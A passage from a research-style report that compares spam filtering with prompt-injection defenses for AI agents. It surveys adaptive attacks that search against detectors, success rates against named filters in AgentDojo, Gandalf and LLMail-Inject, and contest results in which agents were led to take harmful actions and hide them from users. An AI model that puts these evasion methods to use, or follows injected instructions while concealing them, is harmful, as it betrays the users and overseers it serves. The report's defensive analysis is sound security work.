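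Retraining can also do harm. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses data in which a filter trained on misleading mail flagged more legitimate messages as spam.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter as a game scored in points. In one version, the spammer earns 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added to it, so adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile. The filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 point for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message.

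The spammer moves first and finds the easiest change that gets each spam through. The filter then adapts to those changes. When a message looks innocent, the filter works out which spams the spammer could easily have turned into that message and takes their probability into account.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a linguistics mailing list that had received 481 spams. With the 10-point penalty, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of them. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter redesigned to counter the attack missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the redesigned one missed 164. Rewording therefore got more spam through even when the filter was designed to counter it, which is a bad sign for prompt filters.

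These conditions favor the filter, which is given the spammer's exact costs and method and moves last. When the two sides kept adapting to each other, neither won. The filter began treating the innocent-looking words the spammer was using as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then started treating those words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's score alternated between two values.

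In the model, spamming is also a business. A spammer will not pay more for a disguise than the disguise earns, or change a message so much that it no longer sells anything. A defender can therefore succeed by making spam unprofitable, even if some of it gets through.

### Which tricks died out

In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb used SpamAssassin to measure how real spammers had behaved. This open-source filter adds up scores from hundreds of tests, each for one feature of spam, and they tracked how often each test matched messages in a large public archive. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 236 of the 495 tests (48 percent) detected tricks that had all but disappeared by the end of the period, and 64 (13 percent) detected tricks that persisted. The other 195 fluctuated or showed mixed trends.

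Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 other spam messages and found that 51 percent of the tricks had died out and 31 percent had persisted. Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. These can also count a trick as extinct if it was never common, which makes the two studies' agreement on extinction weaker than it looks.

A trick can also disappear for reasons unrelated to filters. Pu and Webb had credited filters with the decline of spam that hid words in HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spams. They found that SpamAssassin's rules against this trick first appeared in 2004 and took this as support for Pu and Webb's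 explanation. But the decline had begun at the end of 2003, so something else, perhaps another company's filter, must have started it.

Guerra and colleagues list spam tricks that went extinct and tricks that persisted. Invalid message identifiers imitating Microsoft's Outlook fell from 23 percent of spam to 1 percent after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13 percent to 1 percent. Spammers could fix both by editing a template. Five of the ten persistent features concern the greeting in which the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one, and all five became more common after SpamAssassin had rules for them. Much spam came from hijacked computers, whose network connections were probably harder for spammers to change than a subject line.

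The rules also became outdated quickly. Of the six versions, the one released in January 2007 did best on spam from 2006, recognizing more than 65 percent of it, but it recognized less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues concluded that SpamAssassin's developers wrote new rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least 10 percent of the total. An attack on a single company would never have reached that share.

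### Judging the sender

Nick Feamster, then a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that "content filters are fighting a losing battle" because spammers can change their text more easily than anyone can build a filter (Georgia Tech, 2006). He proposed looking at how mail travels across the network, which is harder to change.

Large mail services already kept records on senders. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes one service that scored each sending domain and used the score to sort incoming mail. A spammer whose domain had a bad score could not improve it by rewording the message.

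Filters can't rely on a sender's reputation if spammers can pose as that sender, and email originally let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make this harder. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against the domain's published key. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks. According to the email delivery company Twilio, Google requires DMARC from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's finding that its new requirements reduced unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65 percent.

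A spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly, so authentication does not show that a sender is honest. But the spammer has to start with a domain that has no history. Mail services can also limit how much new senders send. According to Unspam.email's *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026), in September 2026 Microsoft began allowing new organizations on its business mail service only 10 percent of the normal quota in their first month and 25 percent in their second.

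Recipients supply most of the evidence about who is sending spam. Kumaran, in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists a sender's network address, domain and authentication among the signals that Google's filters use, and calls users' feedback "key to this filtering process". When somebody marks a message as spam, the filters learn from it, which can help everyone else who gets mail from that sender. Graham's personal filters were hard to predict, but each learned from only one mailbox. Google's filters are somewhat easier to predict but learn from the reports of billions of people.

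Spam filtering works because spammers need enormous volume. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale in *Spamalytics*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam* (2008). Almost 350 million messages over 26 days produced 28 sales, or one per 12.5 million. The researchers still estimated that a spam network the size of Storm, a large one at the time, could earn about $7,000 a day. If filters had let through only a tenth as many messages, spammers would have had to send 3.5 billion to make the same 28 sales, and a campaign of that size is very easy to notice.

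Google now says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malware. In *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Google reports that it blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If Gmail blocked exactly 99.9 percent of spam, about 10,000 messages a minute would still get through, or some 14 million a day, spread over billions of users.

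Google calculated this figure itself, and it can count a message as missed only if somebody recognizes it as unwanted. Google also counts messages, as Vercel counted attempts, so a filter could miss every carefully written message to a company's accountant and still score above 99.9 percent. The figure is still impressive because the attacks change constantly. Google reports that 63 percent of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next.

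### Mail and agents compared

The harm from one missed message depends on whether a person or an AI agent reads it. Dalvi and colleagues call a single spam in the inbox "a relatively insignificant event", and the recipient can delete it in a second. An email assistant that obeys one hostile message may send out personnel records before its owner reads anything. Some agents have little access and can do little damage, but a filter that misses one attack in a thousand is much less reassuring when it protects an agent that can make payments.

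A spammer has to send millions of messages to make a sale, whereas someone attacking an agent may need only one message to work. Sending hundreds of hostile emails to the same mailbox would quickly ruin the sender's reputation, but an attacker who practices on their own copy of the product can send only the version that works. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 test messages were reasonable for getting 10 million spams through, and that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. That reasoning assumes each account is worth very little, but one assistant with access to a company's bank account could justify all 100,000 test messages.

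Spammers are also more limited in what they can write than prompt injection attackers are. Graham counted on sales pitches looking different from ordinary mail. An instruction to an agent doesn't have to be exciting, so it can resemble ordinary mail. The restructuring email that OpenAI described did, and it succeeded in half of the tests.

An agent that reads email can benefit from what the mail service has learned about senders, and Google also uses classifiers to look for malicious instructions to Gemini, according to Leave Me Alone's *AI-powered spam filtering protecting an email inbox*. For most other text, the agent can't reliably tell who the author is. A reputable shop's website may include a review by a stranger, and the agent receives the shop's text and the review as one page. Even in email, a message from a colleague's hijacked account benefits from the colleague's good reputation.

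Missed attacks are also harder to notice than missed spam. A person who finds spam in the inbox knows the filter missed it and can turn the mistake into training data with one click. The owner of a hijacked assistant may see only a normal summary, so nobody reports the attack and the detector gets no new example to learn from. Reports will also be few because attacks are probably a tiny share of what agents read, whereas spam has at times made up as much as 80 percent of email.

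Spam filtering shows that filters can stop bulk attacks even when the attacker rewords every copy, a question React2Shell left open. Spammers have long been able to reword each message, but the large mail services stopped most of their messages anyway by using evidence about the sender and the volume, which rewording does not change. If prompt filters have similar evidence, they should work best against low-effort injections sent to thousands of agents, and worst against an attacker who studies a few valuable agents and writes to each of them once. Google makes a similar distinction among its users and offers a separate protection program for the accounts most at risk of targeted attacks.

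## Attackers who search against the filter

An attacker who studies one valuable agent can search for text that gets past its filter. The attacker tries a text, observes what the system does with it, scores the result, revises the text and repeats. A person can do this by hand, or a program can do it using a language model to write the texts.

The speed of the search depends on how much the attacker learns from each attempt. A thief who learns only whether a four-digit combination lock opened may have to try nearly all 10,000 settings. If the lock clicks whenever one digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time in at most 40 tries. A detector that reports a confidence score provides similar feedback, because the attacker can see which of two blocked texts came closer to passing. A filter that returns only "blocked" or "passed" reveals less, and one that returns nothing reveals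 least. Feedback also helped Lowd and Meek's spammers, who needed far fewer added words once they could send test messages.

### Malware authors paid for feedback

Malware authors have bought this kind of feedback for years from counter-antivirus services, which test whether antivirus products recognize a new file and promise secrecy. VirusTotal offers the same test for free, but it stores every file, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame*, and legitimate scanning services share what they receive with antivirus companies.

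One of the largest was Scan4you, which Ruslans Bondars ran from Latvia from at least 2009 until 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from stores across the United States. The developer of Citadel, a malware toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4you's test into the toolkit so users didn't have to visit the website.

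On May 27, 2025, Dutch, Finnish and American authorities took down AVCheck, a later service of this kind. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls such services essential to malware attacks, because criminals want to know before an attack whether scanners will detect their malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that the same operation also targeted "crypting" services, which disguise malware so that scanners don't recognize it. A customer of both kinds of service could repeatedly revise a file with one and test it against scanners with the other.

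These accounts come from police and prosecutors, and their damage figures cover everything the malware did. Nobody knows how much of that damage antivirus products would have prevented if malware writers had been unable to test against them. But thousands of customers paid to use Scan4you, which is good evidence that the feedback was useful.

Someone attacking a prompt filter often doesn't need such a service, because several well-known detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard, are free to download and test against privately. The police then have no service to shut down, and the detector's maker never receives a copy of the failed attempts. If a company offers its filter only over the internet, it at least has a log of the attempts.

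### The chance of at least one success

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a filter and the model behind it together stop 99 percent of attempts, so that *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent. An attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

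| Chance per try | Chance of a success in 100 tries | Tries needed for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 90 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

If a filter makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is a real obstacle for someone who risks discovery with every message, but a small one for a program that can make 4,603 attempts overnight on a private copy.

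Real tries are not independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate an attacker's chance of success. It underestimates when the attacker learns from failures, because the fiftieth try is then more likely to work than the first. It overestimates when targets differ. For example, if 2 percent of tries succeed against half of a company's assistants and none succeed against the other half, the average success rate is still 1 percent. But 100 tries against an assistant picked at random have only a 43 percent chance of at least one success, and more tries can't raise that chance above 50 percent.

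A defense can also hold for a long time and then fail completely. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 500-round campaigns in which an attacking program tried to make chatbots disclose protected information. The strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgment held for 247 to 277 rounds before they failed, so they would have had a perfect score in a 200-round test.

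In the same campaigns, a filter on the chatbot's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, this would put the true leak rate below about 1 in 5,000 with 95 percent confidence. That limit is only a rough guide because the attacking program revised its own earlier attempts, but the contrast with the other defenses is still large. The result also fits Ball and colleagues' point that output filters are easy to build when the harm is easy to recognize.

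### Twelve defenses, each with its own attack

The best-known test of attackers who search for a way past a defense is *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations released the paper in October 2025, and USENIX Security published it in 2026. They attacked 12 published defenses, using whichever of their methods they thought most likely to work against each. For most of these defenses, the reported attack success rates had been near zero.

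Three of the defenses change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Another three train the model on known attacks. Four are detectors that check text before it reaches the model. The last two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know, such as a secret phrase that the model should be able to repeat unless the incoming text has hijacked it.

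The team had four ways of attacking, all of which follow the loop.

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a text should help. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models and used them against only one defense.
- Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. It made five tries per session, with 32 sessions for each case, and the scores then adjusted its parameters.
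- Search leaves the attacking model unchanged and keeps a pool of earlier attempts. A language model writes new versions of some of them, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10.
- More than 500 people attacked by hand in an online contest.

Most of the tests with search used AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles email, calendars, travel bookings and chat. Each scenario pairs an ordinary user request with an action the attacker wants. The success rate is the share of 80 scenarios in which the search got the agent to take that action within 800 tries. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the success rate was at least 95 percent against both of the prompt-changing defenses tested this way. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it was 96 percent, compared with the 2 percent its developers had reported for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

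MELON, one of the two defenses with a secret, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Secrecy helped somewhat, since on one model search defeated MELON in 95 percent of scenarios when the attacker had a full description of it and in 76 percent when the attacker was told nothing about it.

### What search did to the detectors

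Results for the four detectors depended heavily on the model they protected. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search for two of the four models. The last column gives the median number of tries before the first success, counting only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Median tries (Gemini) |
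|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 46 |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a static test giving false comfort. The fixed attack had a success rate of zero against it, while the search succeeded 71 percent of the time. With Gemini, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so adaptation can't be the main reason they failed. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack without any detector, so all four detectors look perfect in that test even though they may have contributed nothing.

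The search did slightly better against GPT-5 Mini with Protect AI's detector than without it. I wouldn't conclude that the detector helped the attacker, because the search's results vary a lot between runs and the Protect AI results exclude some scenarios.

The last column helps show how much work a defense adds for the attacker, a question Nasr and colleagues had set aside. With Gemini, the detectors raised the median number of tries needed to break a scenario from 13 to between 21 and 46, or 1.6 to 3.5 times as many. This understates PIGuard's effect, since the search never broke 29 percent of the scenarios PIGuard defended. Even so, a patient person could make 46 tries in an afternoon, and a program could make them in a few minutes.

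The independence formula fits these results badly. A median of 46 tries corresponds to a chance of about 1.5 percent per try. If every try in every scenario had that chance of success, the search would have failed after 800 tries in about 6 scenarios per million, but it failed in 29 percent. Evidently, some scenarios were much harder than others, or the search got stuck. Nasr and colleagues report that it usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 tries, and they suspect that several searches in parallel would do better than one long one.

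PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with Gemini, from 74 percent without a detector to 39 percent. Protect AI's detector reduced it to the same 39 percent but stopped far fewer attacks.

According to Nasr and colleagues, many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user, so a detector could block them only by raising many more false alarms. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as part of a larger defense.

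### People against the search program

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges set in AgentDojo. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their text, which is far more than the sender of a hostile email would see, but nobody told them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

Nasr and colleagues compared the contestants with the search program on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison favors the people because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred contestants against a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the program, while the other two people did worse than it. The crowd's advantage was variety, since different people tried different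 ideas and a scenario counted as broken if one idea worked.

Even so, few attempts succeeded. When MELON protected a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before acting, 0.4 percent of submissions succeeded. At that rate, a thousand submissions would produce about four successes, and one is enough for the challenge to count as broken. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that its defense stopped 99.6 percent of expert attacks even though experts had broken it.

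Several features of the study limit what a buyer can conclude from it. In the automated tests of detectors, the attacker received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and few real attackers get that score from a live system. The attacker could also use computing power freely. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defenses by their results, because they tested each defense using its original procedure and an attack chosen to suit it.

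The models also date from 2025, and newer ones are harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that some of the latest models resist almost every attack reused from a public contest, but that a more capable automated attacker still succeeds against them.

### An earlier test with full access

Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reached a similar result seven months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). They tested eight defenses on two agents built from small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and designed an attack for each defense. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases.

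Three of the eight defenses were detectors. One, a learned detector from Protect AI, flagged 61 percent of the original attacks. After the attacks were adapted, it flagged 1 percent of those on one agent and 10 percent of those on the other. Another detector measured perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model, to catch the gibberish that gradient methods tend to produce. It caught 65 percent of the gibberish from a general-purpose attack, but about 1 percent once the attack was adapted to evade the detector.

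The detection rates are better evidence about filters than the headline attack success rates. Without any defense, the Llama agent followed only 9 percent of the original attacks, yet the adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time with defenses in place. The optimized text therefore influenced the model as well as evading the filter, so the filter's failure does not explain the whole increase.

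Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent, the detectors and all the prompts. They tested each defense alone and didn't measure its effect on ordinary use. Their result is close to a worst case for the defender, on models that were already weak in 2025. But when they tried each attack against every defense, it usually worked best against the one it was designed for, which supports the general argument for adaptive testing.

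### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured the effect of giving the attacker more rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, in which the defender did tasks such as reviewing expense claims or weighing referees' verdicts on a conference paper. Each of the 945 battles lasted up to 15 rounds and ended at the first successful attack. The attacker could see its earlier texts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender started afresh each round.

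| Defender | Broken in round 1 | By round 5 | By round 10 | By round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

The percentages are shares of battles. The abstract on the conference's page gives slightly higher final figures, 8.3 to 19.0 percent, which the later full text revises. A test limited to the first round would have shown no failures in two of the three models. The rates were still rising when the battles ended, and the researchers chose 15 rounds only to save computing time.

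More rounds give an attacker more chances as well as more feedback, so the table alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything. Jain and colleagues separated these effects in a smaller experiment on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its own history won 13 of 36 battles, while one that had the same 15 tries but no history won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved computer code that the attacker had already repaired, but the remaining gap of 11 to 0 is very unlikely to be luck.

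The timing of the successes in the main test also supports this. Attackers won 0.3 percent of all battles in the first round. In the second and third rounds, after seeing how the defender replied, they won about 1.7 percent of the remaining battles per round. The rate then fell to about 0.5 percent per round in the last five rounds, probably because attackers had already won the easy scenarios and the hard ones remained, as with the company whose assistants differ.

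Defenders can learn from earlier rounds too. In another experiment with three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 battles against a defender with no memory and 17 of 54 against one that could see those rounds. A filter that checks each message separately lacks this advantage. If it also tracked blocked messages, it might detect someone working toward a version that passes.

The defenders in this benchmark were models without a separate filter or real tools to misuse. The results therefore measure how well models resist a persistent attacker, and provide little information about any particular filter's recall. They do show that a success rate is incomplete without the number of rounds.

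### Attackers who get no reply

Almost all the attackers in these tests received some response to every attempt. A stranger who emails someone else's assistant usually hears nothing back, so the results may not apply to that kind of attacker.

Some tests assume an attacker who does not adapt. The attacker modeled in *PIDS-Bench* picks from six fixed types of injection, learns nothing from the detector and never changes a text in response. A static test on recent attacks is a reasonable guide to how a filter will perform against this kind of attacker, such as a person who copies a published injection and sends it to thousands of addresses.

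Other attackers get a little feedback even without a reply. A thief whose message makes agents redirect payments can't count the failures but can count the payments that arrive. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker only this kind of signal and a small budget, without telling it which defense it faced or what the user had asked for. Against PIGuard, with the older GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from zero for the fixed attacks to 28.0 percent of attacked tasks. That is well below the 49 to 71 percent in the two PIGuard columns above, where the attacker saw the detector's score. The models and tasks also differed, so the missing score may explain only part of the gap.

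Attackers can also collect their feedback before the attack, by practicing on a copy of the system. Jain and colleagues tested a similar approach by replaying the texts from 62 successful battles, unchanged, against all three models. The replays succeeded in 67 percent of trials against the model that had originally failed and in 12 percent against a different model. Success against a different model varied widely depending on the pair. Texts developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but texts developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

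The stranger's chances therefore depend heavily on knowing which product the victim uses. Even 67 percent is probably too high for someone who can send only one email, because each replay could try all the texts from the original battle in sequence until one worked.

An attacker trained in advance can succeed even without feedback. *CoER* (2026) tested an attacking model that had already been trained to attack, allowing it at most three injections per case against an undefended 9-billion-parameter model. It succeeded in 38.75 percent of 1,187 cases with full feedback and 29.57 percent with none. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the attacker never succeeded without the history. Their attackers were general-purpose models that had to learn about the target while attacking it, which probably explains much of the difference.

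The stranger's lack of a reply from the live system is therefore weaker protection than it seems. If anyone can download or rent the filter, the results for searching attackers are the better guide to what a determined stranger can do. A company that builds its own filter and keeps it private should do better, as long as the filter isn't closely related to a public one. It should also hide confidence scores from outsiders, which has almost no downside and keeps attackers from seeing when they are getting closer to a bypass.

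## Public competitions against word filters and detectors

Most of the attackers in the previous section were programs. The best evidence about large numbers of human attackers comes from public contests, in which anyone can try to beat a defended language model. Players adapt to the defense and can usually try as often as they like. Some contests protect the model with a separate filter, while others test only the model.

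### A word check in the Gandalf game

Lakera, an AI security company, has run the online game Gandalf since May 2023. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. In late 2024, Lakera ran a randomized version for five weeks, in which about 15,400 players sent 279,675 prompts. *Gandalf the Red*, by Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues at Lakera (2025), analyzes the results.

The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks. In the simplest task, the chatbot answers general questions. Its weakest defense is one sentence in the system prompt forbidding the chatbot to reveal the password. The word check adds a program that blocks any message containing "password" or "secret" and any reply containing the password itself. The model check instead uses a second call to the same language model to judge, from the message and the reply, whether the password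 has leaked. Another level has a much longer system prompt and no filter, and the last level combines all of these defenses. Players got a hint about each defense and received either the chatbot's reply or a refusal.

The table gives the range across the three models for the general chatbot. A session is one player's attempt at one level.

| Defense | Sessions in which the player failed | Average prompts in a successful session |
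|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | 20–38% | 4–7 |
| Word check | 43–66% | 16–22 |
| Model check | 15–56% | 4–16 |
| Long prompt | 82–93% | 28–35 |
| All combined | 78–100% | 42–87 |

The word check, a list of two forbidden words, made successful players send three to five times as many prompts, but players still won 34 to 57 percent of sessions. Another version reversed the rule and blocked any message that did not mention wizards, and players won 52 to 59 percent of those sessions.

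These comparisons are rough because a player who got bored and left counts as a failure, and only players who had beaten the one-sentence prompt went on to the word check. In the task where the chatbot summarizes text, players failed in 81 percent of sessions with GPT-4o-mini against the prompt alone, but in only 55 percent once the word check was added. The word check can't have helped the attackers, so the failure rate probably fell because the weaker players had already dropped out.

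Pfister and colleagues say the model check did poorly partly because it used the same model as the chatbot, and a text that fools one tends to fool the other. They also spent less time on the check than on the long prompt, and they warn against using the results to rank types of defense.

Combining defenses worked much better. Of the players who had beaten the word check, the model check and the long prompt separately, only 3 to 6 percent went on to beat the combination, depending on the task. When the researchers tested players' final prompts against each of the three defenses, at least one defense blocked 87 percent of them, but all three blocked only 15 percent. Most players had written these prompts against a single defense, so the 87 percent is closer to a static test result.

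Counting alarms also helped. If the combined defense had allowed only three blocked messages per session, it would have ended the session before 75 percent of the attacks that had passed every defense, because players set off alarms while working toward a prompt that passed. But they had no reason to avoid alarms, and an attacker who practices on a private copy sets off none on the live system.

### Teams that wrote their own filters

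In 2024, the machine learning security conference SaTML held a contest in which teams both built and attacked defenses. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The contest is now mainly of historical interest because it used two very old models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

Each defense had to protect a six-character secret in the system prompt. A team could write further instructions for the model, a filter in Python, and a filter that used a language model. Both filters could compare the chatbot's reply with the user's message and then change the reply. The organizers accepted 44 of 72 defenses and rejected those that made the chatbot too unhelpful.

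The attackers received no description of the defenses. They could practice on each one as much as they liked, with changing secrets, before a scored phase with a fixed secret and a limited number of tries. In 137,063 chats, they extracted a secret 5,461 times (4 percent) and broke every defense at least once.

Many teams filtered out forbidden words, and the winning attackers avoided those words. Attackers often assumed that other teams had built defenses like their own, and they were usually right. The three winning defenses planted false secrets in the prompt to mislead attackers and used Python to remove the real one from replies. None of them relied heavily on a model-based filter. The false secrets did not change, and attackers eventually learned to recognize them.

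A defense that protects one known string can search every reply for that string, an advantage that an email assistant's filter lacks. Attackers still got past every such defense.

### An email assistant behind several detectors

Of these contests, LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft ran with other institutions, is the closest to the email example in this report. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. A player wrote one email to a simulated user whose assistant summarized mail or answered questions about it. The player won if the assistant then sent a particular message to an outside address without the user having asked it to.

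The organizers told players which defense they faced and how it worked, and did not penalize failed attempts. After each submission, players learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether the defense had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the sending tool with the right address and content. They never saw the assistant's reply.

Three of the defenses were detectors. Prompt Shield is Microsoft's commercial text classifier. TaskTracker is a probe that compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to see whether the task has changed. The third was a judge, a language model instructed to look for injections. Another level combined these detectors with a way of marking the emails as data.

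The table shows results from the first phase. The share of teams is for the task of stealing a sales forecast from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The average number of tries covers all tasks and both models, but only teams that eventually succeeded. Recall is the share of attacks caught in a later replay of 25,323 attacks that had made the assistant call the sending tool.

| Defense | Teams that beat it | Average tries before first success | Recall in replay |
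|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | not reported | 99.8% |

The judge had a recall of 99.4 percent in the replay, missing only about 150 of the 25,323 attacks, but about a third of the teams that tried to beat it succeeded. Players had aimed many of the attacks in the replay at other defenses, and the judge caught almost all of those. A team working against the judge could keep rewriting its email until one version passed, which was enough to win.

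The judge was still much better than the classifier, since teams needed on average nearly six times as many tries to beat it. The number of tries varied widely between teams, and a few teams that needed thousands raised the averages. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the classifier's weakness to the ordinary instructions in real email, which can look much like attacks.

Evading the detectors partly conflicted with controlling the assistant. The assistant called the sending tool in about 19 percent of submissions that at least one detector flagged and 4 percent of those that none flagged. Some of this gap probably comes from harmless messages that players sent to see how the detectors responded. But attackers who disguised an instruction well enough to evade detection also risked making it too weak for the assistant to follow. A filter can therefore make attacks less likely to succeed even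 when it doesn't catch them.

Munirathinam's regular expressions caught 978 of 1,000 texts from LLMail-Inject, the best score in that earlier comparison. Only about 3,000 of the contest's 208,095 distinct texts both passed the defenses and made the assistant call the tool, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 14 of them. A filter could miss all 14 and still catch more than 98 percent of the sample.

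### A blocklist made from last season's attacks

For the second phase, the organizers built something very close to a signature filter. They took sentences from successful first-phase attacks and had a language model paraphrase each one. They used the paraphrases to set a threshold for how similar a new sentence had to be to each original sentence before the filter blocked it. Each original sentence had its own threshold because a single one would have been too strict for some sentences and too loose for others.

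This method has a mathematical guarantee about how many paraphrases it will miss, but the guarantee covers only paraphrases from the same program. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that it does not cover attackers who adapt.

The organizers also updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge, and gave the assistant stricter instructions. Nobody beat all of these defenses together when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini, the best result for a defense in any of these contests. But the second phase was shorter and drew about a quarter as many submissions. Three teams also beat the full set of defenses when it protected Phi-3, a weaker model, according to a leaderboard from that phase. Because the organizers changed everything at once, nobody can tell how much the blocklist contributed.

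The full set also raises false alarms, since a similar combination flagged 10 percent of 1,000 real office emails. Players found new wordings that got past the updated classifier, which caught 68 percent of the first-phase attacks in the replay but only 49 percent of those from the second phase, when players were writing against it. The judge's recall fell much less, from 99.4 to 96.5 percent.

### Larger contests without a separate filter

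The largest contests test agents whose only defense is the model's own training. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one with 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behavior. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks. Gray Swan (2025) reports 62,000 successful attacks and $171,800 in prizes.

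A newer contest, held in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Players controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page. They knew which action they had to cause and saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. To win, they usually also had to keep the agent from mentioning the attack in its answer to the user.

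The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts, but only about a quarter of those counted as successes because in the rest it didn't conceal the action well enough.

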